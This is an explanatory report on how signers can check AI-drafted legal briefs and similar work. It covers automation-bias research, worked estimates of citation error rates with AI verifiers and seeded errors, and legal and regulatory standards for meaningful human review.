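Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether people rely less on automation when they expect to answer for their work. Students did a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer of the unreported problems and followed fewer of the wrong instructions than students who were not accountable. Accountability for other parts of the task did not bring the same improvement.

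So it matters what signers are held accountable for. A certificate may be about accuracy, but a firm that praises fast turnaround and never examines quality in effect holds its signers accountable for speed.

Making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect in a similar experiment in a simulator, reported in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998). Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Professionals may already feel as responsible as an experimenter can make them feel, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Dratsch has recommended making radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, but his mammography experiment did not test this.

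The evidence from court filings is even harder to interpret. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number grew each year despite predictions that sanctions would deter careless filers. But AI use was growing too, so sanctions may have prevented many more fabrications even though the total rose. There is also no comparison group of unsigned filings.

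### Do named partners do better audits?

Audit rules offer a natural test of the effect of signing, because regulators have required partners to sign, in their own names, audits they were already responsible for. The UK did so in 2009. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared audits before and after the change, with companies in other countries as a control. After the change, UK companies had fewer of the unexplained accounting adjustments that can indicate manipulation, and auditors qualified their opinions more often. Audit fees also rose.

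Studies elsewhere have not found the same benefit. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no evidence that a signature requirement improved audits in the Netherlands. In the US, audit firms have had to name the partner in a public filing since 2017. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used several comparison groups and found little evidence that the rule improved audit quality.

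The studies may disagree because the rules differ. Signing a report personally may affect a partner more than having the firm put their name on a form. The UK rule also took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful, and a control group from other countries may not fully account for that. All the studies relied on indirect signs of audit quality, since nobody knows how many errors an audit misses.

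On this evidence, adding a visible name has at most a modest effect. The studies provide little information about what would happen without a responsible person, because every audit had one, both before and after the rules changed.

### Signing at the top of a form

A well-known 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues seemed to show that people who signed a declaration before filling in a form lied less than those who signed at the end. In their largest experiment, customers of a car insurer who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, which would tend to raise their premiums. Several government agencies adopted the idea.

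The original researchers and two colleagues later failed to reproduce the result. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 participants, or in a close repeat of one original experiment with another 1,235. In 2021, three researchers who write the blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

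Drafters therefore have no good reason to expect that putting the certificate at the top of a filing will make signers more honest. Even a sound result would have been of limited use here, because the experiments measured lying, whereas most signers who miss an error honestly believe the work is correct.

### Ways of arranging a review

Changing how people review has better support than changing how they sign, though every arrangement has a cost.

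| Arrangement | Tested on | Gain | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then see the AI's answer | Veterinary radiologists and online participants | Less deference to AI | People also reject more good advice, and dislike the process |
| Allow more time for each case | Radiologists working without AI | Fewer serious misses | Fewer cases per day |
| Explain the AI's answer | Clinicians and many laboratory groups | Mixed | Can add little when the AI is wrong |
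| Hide answers that are likely to mislead | Clinicians, by recalculating earlier results | Fewer misled readings | Also hides some correct answers |
| Give people and AI separate parts of the job | Many groups, compared across experiments | Larger average gains | May reflect other differences between the experiments |

#### Judging first

Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to find abnormalities in X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not make them slower. Judging first protects a signer's independence, but it improves accuracy only if the signer is good at choosing between the two answers.

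*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a laboratory study with 199 online participants. Designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-review tool that takes this approach. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before seeing the AI's, and the tool then shows the two side by side, with excerpts from the source. Zhang, Lu and Zhu have not measured whether the tool helps reviewers catch more errors.

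#### Allowing enough time

Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10% to 26.6%. The experiment was very small and did not involve AI, but it supports the idea behind the workload limits on cervical screening.

Time pressure can also make people give up on careful review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

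A thorough review may take longer than doing the work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than they would need to write their own, based on researchers' analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians. When review takes that long, a manager who introduced AI drafting to save time will be tempted to shorten it.

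#### Explaining the answer

Evidence on whether AI explanations help is inconsistent. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit in 2024, but their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and about nine with them, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The difference between the two declines was not statistically significant.

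Feedback may explain some of the inconsistency. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 results. Explanations were associated with better results than either people or AI achieved alone when participants learned afterwards whether they had been right, and with worse results when they did not. Signers rarely get such feedback because most missed errors never come to light, but a firm could provide it by planting errors and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

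Explanations also need to make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), 731 online participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easy to check, and when a correct answer paid more. A link to the exact page of a contract should help for the same reason, although checking a contract is very different from solving a maze. A paragraph of fluent reasoning gives the signer more to read and may not make the claim easier to test.

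#### Hiding answers or dividing the work

The researchers in the knee study found that the AI was most likely to mislead when its output was in a middle range of uncertainty. They estimated from their existing readings, without running a new experiment, that hiding the AI's diagnosis in those cases would have cut automation bias by 41.7%. Vanderbilt University's *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) summarises a 2026 study by Brown and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion. Hiding an answer is only possible when something signals that it may be wrong, so this would not help with errors the AI makes confidently.

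People and AI can also do different parts of the job. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues linked this division of labor to better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. The 2024 analysis had included only three such experiments, too few to show a clear benefit. For a clinical note, the AI might list every fact the consultation established and check each one against the draft, while the physician judges whether a missing fact matters. Fox and colleagues tested the AI's part. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. It did better than the ordinary AI checkers, but a physician who looked only at the flagged facts would still miss most of the omissions.

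## How much to check: a worked calculation

A checker that misses 40% of errors may be good enough for a two-page letter but far too weak for a long brief. To decide how much checking a document needs, a signer has to combine the share of errors the checker catches with the number of places an error could occur and the chance of an error in each.

The example in this section is an AI-drafted brief with 40 citations. The error to worry about is citing a real case that does not support the point, which a simple lookup would miss.

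| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a citation has this error | 2% | A guess |
| AI verifier's catch rate | 60% | Verma's test of GPT-5.4 on wrong pages in court opinions |
| AI verifier's false alarm rate | 13% | The same test |
| Signer corrects every error the AI flags | Always | A simplification |
| Signer's catch rate on errors the AI passed | 70% | A guess |
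| The same, if the signer relaxes | 35% | A guess |
| Time to check one citation | 10 minutes | A guess |
| Errors and misses are independent | Yes | A simplification, relaxed below |

The 2% is plausible. Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT draft legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the citations in them. About 25% of the early models' citations were invented or had the wrong case name, compared with 1.23% for the best model and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers did not count real cases that failed to support the point they were cited for, so a firm would have to measure that rate on its own drafts.

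### From one citation to the whole brief

Each citation has a 98% chance of being sound. The chance that all 40 are sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one error is about 55%. The general formula is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

Here r is the remaining error rate per citation and n is the number of citations.

The verifier leaves only 40% of the errors in place, so r falls from 2% to 0.8% and the chance of at least one error falls to about 27.5%. It also wrongly flags 13% of the 39 or so sound citations, or about five per brief. It finds only about half a real error per brief on average, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct. In Liu and colleagues' test, 41% of GPT-5's flags were correct, but about a quarter of the citations in that test were faulty. When errors are rare, most flags will be false alarms even if the verifier is fairly good.

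A person then reads the citations that the AI passed. The table compares the effect of a careful reader with that of one who reads less carefully because the AI found nothing, as reviewers in several experiments did.

| Checks | Remaining error rate per citation | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 55% |
| AI only | 0.8% | 27.5% |
| Careful person only | 0.6% | 21% |
| AI, then a careful person | 0.24% | 9% |
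| AI, then a relaxed person | 0.52% | 19% |

A relaxed signer with the AI verifier does barely better than a careful signer without it. If the signer caught fewer than 25% of the bad citations that the verifier passed, the brief would be safer without the verifier.

The chance of an error depends on a brief's length as well as on care. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations. Even at the careful pair's error rate of 0.24%, a brief with 1,000 citations would have a 91% chance of containing at least one error.

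A better verifier also helps a lot. In Verma's test on briefs, the same model caught 82% of the wrong pages. At that catch rate, the AI alone would lower the chance of an error to 13%.

### What independence means

The formula assumes that citation errors are independent. Real errors often cluster, for instance when a drafter misreads one case and cites it five times. Suppose the 40 citations came in eight groups of five, and each group was either entirely correct or entirely wrong. The average number of errors per brief would be the same, but only 15% of briefs would have any, and those would usually have five.

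Multiplying the two miss rates also assumes that the errors the AI misses are no harder for the person to catch than the ones the AI catches. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula that avoids this assumption. The share of errors that both checkers miss is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how far they tend to miss the same errors. Ghanem applies the formula to an AI that writes software and another that checks it, but it works equally well for two checkers.

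Suppose half the errors are obvious and half are subtle. The AI misses 10% of the obvious ones and 70% of the subtle ones, which averages 40%. The person misses 5% and 55%, which averages 30%. Both miss 0.5% of the obvious errors and 38.5% of the subtle ones, which averages 19.5%. Multiplying the two averages would give only 12%. The difference of 7.5 percentage points is the covariance. It raises the chance of an error in the brief from 9% to 14%, even though the person checks just as carefully.

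### What a sample can and cannot show

A firm that can't check everything might check a random sample of citations from all its briefs. Suppose it checks 300 and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be about 5%, so the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 1%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives this upper limit approximately.

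Small samples show much less. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports that a second check of 40 decisions found no disagreements, but the true disagreement rate could still have been about 7%. The second checker was also an AI, so the two might have agreed on some wrong answers.

The 1% limit holds only if the reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch 70%, the limit rises to about 1.4%. The firm also needs a fresh sample when it changes its drafting model or takes on a different kind of case.

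Even with a 1% error rate per citation, about a third of 40-citation briefs would contain an error. To show that no more than 5% of briefs contain one, the firm would have to sample about 2,300 citations and find no errors. A much smaller sample can expose a bad process. If 5% of citations were wrong, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

All of this describes the firm's work overall, not the particular brief someone is about to sign. Checking only part of that brief doesn't help much. If the signer checks five of the 40 citations after the AI and finds them sound, the chance that the brief contains an error falls only from 27.5% to 24.5%, because the other 35 are as doubtful as before.

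Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, reach a similar result from different assumptions. In one example, a document contains 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a reviewer checks 5. The reviewer misses both false claims 76% of the time. If the document was equally likely to be entirely sound or to have two false claims, finding no errors in those 5 raises the chance that it is sound from 50% to 57%. By their formula, the reviewer must check 20 claims without finding an error to reach 80%, and 27 to reach 90%.

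Bańka and Chudziak also show that padding makes a clean check less informative. They built documents from claims already labelled true or false, and again checked five claims in each. When the check found no errors, a 10-claim document had an 82% chance of being sound, but an 80-claim document had only a 53% chance. An AI that adds many sound but unnecessary citations to a brief therefore makes its errors harder to find.

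### Measuring a reviewer with seeded errors

The reviewer's 70% catch rate is a guess, but a firm can measure the rate by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 14 of 20, the best estimate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%. For the example brief, the chance of a remaining error could then be from 5% to 15%. If they catch 140 of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%.

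Chatrath and colleagues suggest working out the weakest human review that would still meet a target. If the firm wants no more than 5% of its briefs to contain an error, its reviewers must catch at least 84% of the errors the AI passes. A score of 14 out of 20, or 70%, doesn't quite rule out a true catch rate that high, but it is far from enough to show one.

Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real errors are left. Suppose the reviewers who caught 14 of the 20 seeded errors also found seven real errors in the same batch. If they caught real errors at the same 70% rate, the batch had about ten, and about three remain. This works only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

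The firm should therefore plant errors that its verifier has already passed. An invented case name would be a poor choice because the AI would probably catch it before it reached a person. Ghanem proposes a similar test for the verifier, comparing how often it misses the drafting AI's own errors with how often it misses independently planted ones. If it misses 60% of the drafter's errors but only 40% of the planted ones, a test using only planted errors would understate its miss rate. In the example brief, the chance of an error remaining after the AI check would be 38% instead of 27.5%.

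Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, which is why an early air-defence system did it to the people watching its radar screens. But planted errors can remain in the final work if reviewers miss them, as they missed six in this example. If the person who removes the missed errors afterwards has a 2% chance of overlooking each one, there is an 11% chance that at least one ends up in a filing. The firm would then have given a court a false citation that it had planted deliberately, and a judge may not accept its quality-control programme as an excuse.

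A safer method is to plant errors only in a copy and log them. Software can then block the filing if any logged error appears in the final text. The signer must still review the clean version, since that is the document they certify. Using old briefs that nobody will file is safer still, though reviewers who recognise a test may check more carefully than usual.

### When checking costs more than drafting

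Checking all 40 citations in the brief at ten minutes each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Someone who can concentrate on this work for six hours a day gets through 36 citations, slightly less than one brief. A firm that produces five such briefs a day would need six people to check them.

It is best to start with the citations that the verifier flagged. Checking these five or six citations takes about 56 minutes and finds half an error on average, or one error for every two hours of work. Checking the citations that the AI passed takes 5 hours and 44 minutes and finds one error for every 26 hours of work, which is about $7,700 per error at $300 an hour. On cost alone, checking them is worthwhile if a missed error does more than $7,700 of harm on average. Most fines for fabricated citations have been smaller than that, but a lost client or a suspended licence could easily cost more.

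Whether AI drafting saves time depends on how long the brief would have taken by hand. Suppose a lawyer needs 12 hours to research and write it, including reading the cases, but only two hours to prompt an AI and edit its draft. The lawyer can then spend up to ten hours checking the draft's 40 citations, or 15 minutes each, before AI drafting becomes slower. At ten minutes per citation, the lawyer saves 3 hours and 20 minutes. With 60 citations, that saving would disappear. This could happen, because Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones.

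In an example from Above the Law's *Like Lawyers in Pompeii* (2026), AI cuts research from six hours to 30 minutes, but the lawyer then spends ten hours checking and correcting the citations, which is well past the break-even point. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues more generally that checking can cancel the time AI saves lawyers. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply from a practitioner's point of view, objects that the argument lacks new empirical evidence and that firms use AI for much more than legal research. The arithmetic supports both sides, because whether AI saves time depends on the task. It is most likely to do so on work that takes a long time to write but can be checked quickly.

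Williams lists several options for a lawyer who is past the break-even point, including doing without the tool, using it only for parts that are easy to verify, and checking what is practical while accepting the remaining risk. The last option may leave the lawyer liable.

### Dividing a fixed amount of time

Suppose the signer has dealt with the flags and has 150 minutes left for the 34 citations that the AI passed. Of these, 24 are easy, such as a familiar rule quoted from one page. Each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and takes eight minutes to check. The other ten are hard, such as a comparison with the facts of another case. Each has a 2% chance of being wrong and takes 15 minutes. The signer catches 70% of the errors in the citations they check properly.

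| How the signer spends the time | Chance of at least one error left |
|---|---|
| 18 easy citations | 23% |
| 9 easy and 5 hard | 20% |
| All 10 hard citations | 17% |
| All 34, hurriedly, catching only 35% | 19% |
| All 34, properly, taking 342 minutes | 9% |

Checking the hard citations first is best here because a minute spent on them finds about twice as many errors as a minute spent on the easy ones. In general, a signer can rank citations by multiplying the chance of an error by the chance of catching it and the harm it would do, then dividing by the minutes needed to check, and start with the highest result. If each hard citation took more than 32 minutes to check, the signer should start with the easy ones, even though the hard ones would still be more likely to be wrong.

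*Give Up to Get More* (2026) found a similar result for dividing AI models' computing time among problems. On hard sets of problems, giving more time to the more difficult ones gained little, because the models would never solve many of them. The paper recommends allocating time according to how much the next unit of it is likely to achieve.

Spreading the time over all 34 citations leaves less than five minutes for each. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes this trade-off in its model of human review, where adding checks to a fixed budget leaves less effort for each one. In the example, checking every citation quickly is better than checking only the hard ones if the signer still catches more than about 44% of the errors at that pace. A firm could measure this rate by planting errors and counting how many the signer catches.

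A firm that wants to estimate error rates across several kinds of work, rather than catch errors in one brief, should divide its time differently. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) uses a square-root rule. The number of human checks for each task is proportional to the square root of its importance times its remaining uncertainty (measured as a variance), divided by the cost per check. A task with four times the uncertainty gets twice as many checks. The paper's method, which learns the uncertainties as it goes, needed up to 22.7% fewer human checks than an even split in simulations, but at most 4.5% fewer in a real survey. An even split is often good enough unless the tasks differ a lot.

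The signer should also check a few easy citations at random, in case they are less reliable than they look. Checking two per brief would take 16 minutes. After 150 briefs, the firm would have a sample of 300, enough to notice if easy citations were wrong several times as often as it had assumed.

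## What could count as a reasonable inquiry when AI drafts the work

Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, but it doesn't say how many cases to read or how long to spend. Courts, regulators and professional bodies have since suggested at least four standards that a signer of AI-drafted work could follow:

- Redo standard: the signer could have produced the work without AI.
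- Check-everything standard: the signer personally checks every item that has a source to check it against.
- Proportionate standard: the signer checks more or less depending on the task and on the tool's tested record.
- Validated-process standard: the signer certifies that a tested process produced the work and that people checked samples of its output.

North Carolina's engineering board uses the redo standard, and California's courts apply the check-everything standard to citations. The FRC's guidance for auditors comes close to the validated-process standard.

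### One brief under each standard

Suppose the AI made four mistakes in the 40-citation brief from the previous section. The brief quotes a sentence that does not appear in the cited case. It cites a real case that does not support the point. It claims that nobody served a certain notice, although the notice is in the court record. It also leaves out a recent decision of the same court that goes against the client. The last mistake is an error of omission, and the other three are errors of commission.

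Suppose, as before, that checking a citation takes ten minutes, writing the brief by hand takes 12 hours and drafting it with AI takes two hours. Suppose the brief also makes 30 statements about the record, each of which takes four minutes to check. The times below leave out reading the brief itself, because the signer does that under every standard.

Being able to redo the brief takes no extra work, but it catches no mistakes unless the signer uses that ability. Repeating the research and writing would take another 12 hours. Comparing the two versions would probably expose all four mistakes, since a competent lawyer who researched the question afresh should find the recent decision, but the firm would have been better off not using the AI.

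Under the check-everything standard, the signer spends 6 hours and 40 minutes checking citations and 2 hours checking the record. This should expose the false quotation and the misstatement about the notice, and probably the case that does not support the point it is cited for. The signer would find the missing decision only by luck, perhaps because one of the cited cases mentions it.

A signer using the proportionate standard might have software compare every quotation with the official text and an AI verifier check whether each case supports its point. Following up the verifier's flags takes about 56 minutes. The signer then reads the ten hardest cases that the verifier passed (150 minutes), checks the ten most important statements about the record (40 minutes), and spends an hour searching, without the drafting AI, for adverse decisions.

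Under the validated-process standard, the firm tests its whole system on 300 citations, which takes 50 hours. If it then uses the system for 150 briefs, the test works out to 20 minutes per brief, and following up on the flags takes another 56 minutes.

| Standard | False quotation | Unsupportive case | Misstated record | Missing decision | Checking time | Cost at $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
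| Redo, if the signer really does it | Found | Probably found | Probably found | Probably found | 12 hours | $3,600 |
| Check everything | Found | Probably found | Probably found | Found only by luck | 8 hours 40 minutes | $2,600 |
| Proportionate | Found by software | Probably found | Found if it matters to the argument | Probably found | 5 hours 6 minutes | $1,530 |
| Validated process | Found by software | 60% chance | Found only if the process covers the record | Found only if the process includes a search | 1 hour 16 minutes | $380 |

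A signer who meets the check-everything standard can still miss errors. On the previous section's assumptions, a careful person who reads all 40 cases without an AI verifier leaves a 21% chance that at least one case doesn't support the point it is cited for. The proportionate signer leaves a 17% chance and spends about half as long on citations. Reading every case and also using the verifier would cut the chance to 9%. These figures rest partly on guesses, and a signer with a poor verifier would do worse.

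A court could add the hour of independent searching to any of the standards. Apart from redoing the research, it is the only step here likely to turn up the missing decision.

The validated process saves time only for a firm that uses it often. If a new model version required the firm to repeat the test after ten briefs, testing would add five hours per brief. The total would be almost six hours per brief, more than under the proportionate standard, and the process would catch fewer errors.

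### The ABA's proportionate standard

The main statement of the proportionate standard is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024. It is advisory because the states write the binding rules for lawyers. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", though they may draw on other people's expertise. How much they must verify depends on the tool and "the specific task that it performs".

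The opinion allows lawyers to check an AI tool's output less if they have already tested the tool. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set and found them accurate. Experience with a tool made for legal work may also justify less checking, if it gives the lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

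This is sensible, but the opinion doesn't specify how large the test should be. If a lawyer checks 20 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Good results on one task may also be a poor guide to the next. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from a large set of long ones. The lawyer may not notice how different the tasks are. A model can also change while keeping the same name, which makes an old test less useful.

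The opinion is stricter about court filings, where lawyers must review an AI's analysis and citations before submitting them and correct any errors, including a failure to mention controlling authority. The contract example therefore does little to justify leaving a brief's citations unchecked. An AI's good test record could reasonably affect how long the lawyer spends on each citation, but it matters much more for work that stays inside the office.

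### New York's rules and the missing evidence

A lawyer can adjust how much to check a tool's work based on its track record only if that record exists. Williams examined ten sources of guidance for lawyers and courts in New York (rules, reports, ethics opinions and sets of training materials) and concluded that the guidance depends on evidence nobody has produced.

New York's court system adopted its current AI policy, Part 161, in March 2026, effective June 1. The policy permits the use of AI and includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge has adopted the rule, filers must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, "carefully review" the filing, and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material. Their signature certifies that they did the review. The same requirements apply to people without lawyers.

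A filer deciding how far to rely on a tool would need to know how often it fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Williams found that studies of legal AI mostly measure how often particular tools fail, at a single point in time and by methods too different to compare. The studies rarely cover how serious the failures are or how easy they are to catch.

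Williams argues that New York's institutions have relied on procedures instead of this evidence, such as written policies, training courses, small private trials and human review. A state bar committee acknowledged that independent benchmarks were not available and questioned whether lawyers could supervise tools they did not understand, but still told lawyers to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security". The court system approves AI tools for its own staff, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task.

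At least one judge has had to improvise a way to check an AI tool's reliability. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check a damages calculation. The judge asked Copilot a simple investment question on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. This was reasonable to try, but three answers to one question are very little evidence of a tool's error rate.

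Williams is right that a certificate of review doesn't show whether the review worked, but Williams's criticism of private trials seems too harsh. A firm that plants errors in its own old briefs tests its tool on the kind of document it will file, and Williams concedes that public benchmarks seldom match a lawyer's actual work. Most private trials are too small and go unrecorded. A large firm can fix both problems, but a legal aid office or a tenant facing eviction can't. This is a good reason to support Williams's proposal that computer scientists build shared benchmarks and testing kits that organisations can run on their own files.

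### Can a reader find what the text leaves out?

Williams makes the stronger claim that reviewing the text can't, "even in principle", satisfy a duty that covers omissions. A reviewer can catch a false quotation by checking its source, but can find a missing case only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do.

The argument holds for a reader who knows only what is on the page, but a real signer knows more. Williams cites a New York judge's complaint about "jurisdictional slippage", in which AI-drafted filings ignore controlling decisions of the state's own appeals courts. An experienced signer could often notice this just by reading, because a brief on New York law that cites only federal and Californian cases is probably missing something. But if the brief cites three sound New York decisions, reading it would not reveal that a fourth changed the law last spring.

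The signer can still find the fourth decision without redoing the whole brief, by looking up the three older decisions in a citator, a database that lists later cases citing a given case. The New York City Bar Association's advice to supplement AI research with human research is a good remedy because repeating the search takes much less time than rewriting the brief.

The conclusion should therefore be narrower than Williams's. A signer has to repeat some of the research, and a rule that defines review as reading the output or checking its citations doesn't require this. Neither *Noland*'s rule nor the Tenth Circuit's new one requires it.

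### The precedent of machine review in discovery

Lawyers already certify some work that no person has fully checked. In discovery, the process of exchanging evidence before a US trial, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other requests. A large company may have millions of emails to search. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer signs the response and certifies, after a "reasonable inquiry", that it follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable.

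*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) was the first decision in which a US court approved the use of machine learning for this search. Women who worked in public relations had sued their employer for sex discrimination, and there were more than three million emails to search. The approved method worked roughly as follows:

1. Lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 emails as relevant or irrelevant, and added others they had found by searching.
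2. Software learned from these labels and ranked the remaining emails.
3. Over seven rounds, lawyers reviewed at least 500 more emails each time and corrected the software.
4. Lawyers then checked a random sample of 2,399 emails that the software had rejected, to see whether it had missed anything important.

The women's lawyers objected that nobody could certify the result as complete. Judge Andrew Peck replied that Rule 26(g) did not require this for responses to document requests, and that with so many emails no lawyer could honestly promise completeness under any search method. The rule requires certifying completeness only for certain disclosures that parties must make without a request.

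The sample of rejected emails is important because it lets the reviewer estimate how many relevant emails the software missed. Suppose the software rejects 2.9 million emails, and 24 of the 2,399 in the sample turn out to be relevant. At that rate of 1%, the rejected pile probably contains about 29,000 relevant emails. If the software had correctly selected another 87,000, there would be about 116,000 relevant emails in total, and its catch rate would be 87,000 ÷ 116,000, or 75%.

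A review that catches 75% of the relevant documents may do better than people reading everything. Peck relied partly on a 2011 comparison by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, in which technology-assisted reviews found about 77% of the relevant documents on average and manual reviews about 59%. In a sampling-based review, the lawyer who signs hasn't read most of the emails. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they used a reasonable process and tested it, as under the validated-process standard.

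### Do these statistics carry over to a drafted text?

Williams accepts the discovery precedent but argues that it does not extend to AI drafting. In discovery, machine review sorts a fixed set of documents, people can determine the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the law accepts a rate of success. A brief is a single piece of writing, so there is nothing to sample, and a judgment about one brief does not carry over to the next.

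This is only partly true of citations. A firm that files 150 briefs a year may cite 6,000 sources, and a person can check whether a citation is sound in about ten minutes. The firm can therefore estimate the share of citations that are wrong, much as Peck's lawyers could estimate what the software had missed.

The objection is stronger for omissions. A database of court decisions is also a fixed set, but a lawyer may be looking for one decision among 100,000, and a random sample of 2,399 would have only a 2.4% chance of including it. Sampling works in discovery because thousands of relevant emails may be missing. It is also hard to establish a right answer about an argument's quality, since good lawyers disagree.

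Courts also tolerate far more errors in discovery than in briefs. In a 2018 antitrust case about chicken prices, the court-ordered protocol treated finding about 70–80% of the relevant documents as consistent with an adequate review. A lawyer who filed a brief in which 20% of the citations were false would be sanctioned.

Sampling a firm's work can help a signer decide where to look. It is also relevant to whether the signer's inquiry was reasonable, because Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, not perfection. But it can't replace checking the brief, because it measures the firm's work overall rather than the document the lawyer is signing.

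Discovery also has a safeguard that drafting lacks. In *Da Silva Moore*, the employer agreed to show its opponents the emails used to train the software, including those labeled irrelevant, so they could challenge the labels. Nobody outside a law firm normally sees how it tested its drafting tool.

### Proving that the review happened

A judge who asks whether a lawyer reviewed a brief usually has only the lawyer's word for it. According to Williams, one New York judge concluded that courts can currently get evidence only of how the work was done, such as draft histories and logs of a person's instructions to the AI. Three recent measures in other fields show what such evidence might include.

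#### California's police reports

Some police officers use software that drafts reports from their body-camera audio. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 has required police agencies to have a policy for reports that AI wrote fully or in part. Each of these reports must disclose the use of AI and name the program. The officer must sign the report, verifying that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

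The officer certifies more than a lawyer does under Rule 11, because the certificate covers the truth of the facts and not just a belief formed after inquiry. This stricter standard is reasonable for an officer who was there.

The retained draft could show a defence lawyer that the officer corrected a wrong street name but left in a threat that nobody made. If the draft and the report are identical, the officer may have skipped the review or found nothing to correct. The recordings the AI worked from would help to show which happened, so they matter at least as much as the draft.

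#### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law on automated decisions, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. The state's new regulations describe in unusual detail what real human review looks like, although the law is not a signature rule. The law applies to technology used "to materially influence a consequential decision". Without that wording, employers could avoid the law by claiming that a person had made the decision.

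Under the rules the attorney general adopted on November 19, 2026, that claim is not enough. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, describes the rules' example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews the candidates and also sees an AI's score for each one. The state presumes that the score influenced the decision, because the manager saw it. The manager can rebut the presumption with evidence of having:

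- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the expertise to make an independent review

A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list can't rebut the presumption. If the presumption stands, the employer must tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what role the tool played. The candidate may then ask for a human review, in which AI "may not assist".

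California's new privacy regulations, which take effect on the same day, contain a similar but shorter test. Under it, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The test has no explicit time requirement, although a reviewer with 15 seconds per case can't do much of the analysis it requires.

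Colorado's presumption fits the evidence that people may not notice when an AI has misled them. The state's list is less convincing where it lets an employer point to a decision that went against the AI's output. An honest reviewer will rarely disagree with a tool that is usually right, and an employer might occasionally overrule it just to create evidence.

The rules are not yet final, and they would not apply to legal briefs. A court has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. But a lawyer who read a verifier's clean report before signing could usefully answer the same questions by recording which cases they opened and how long they spent.

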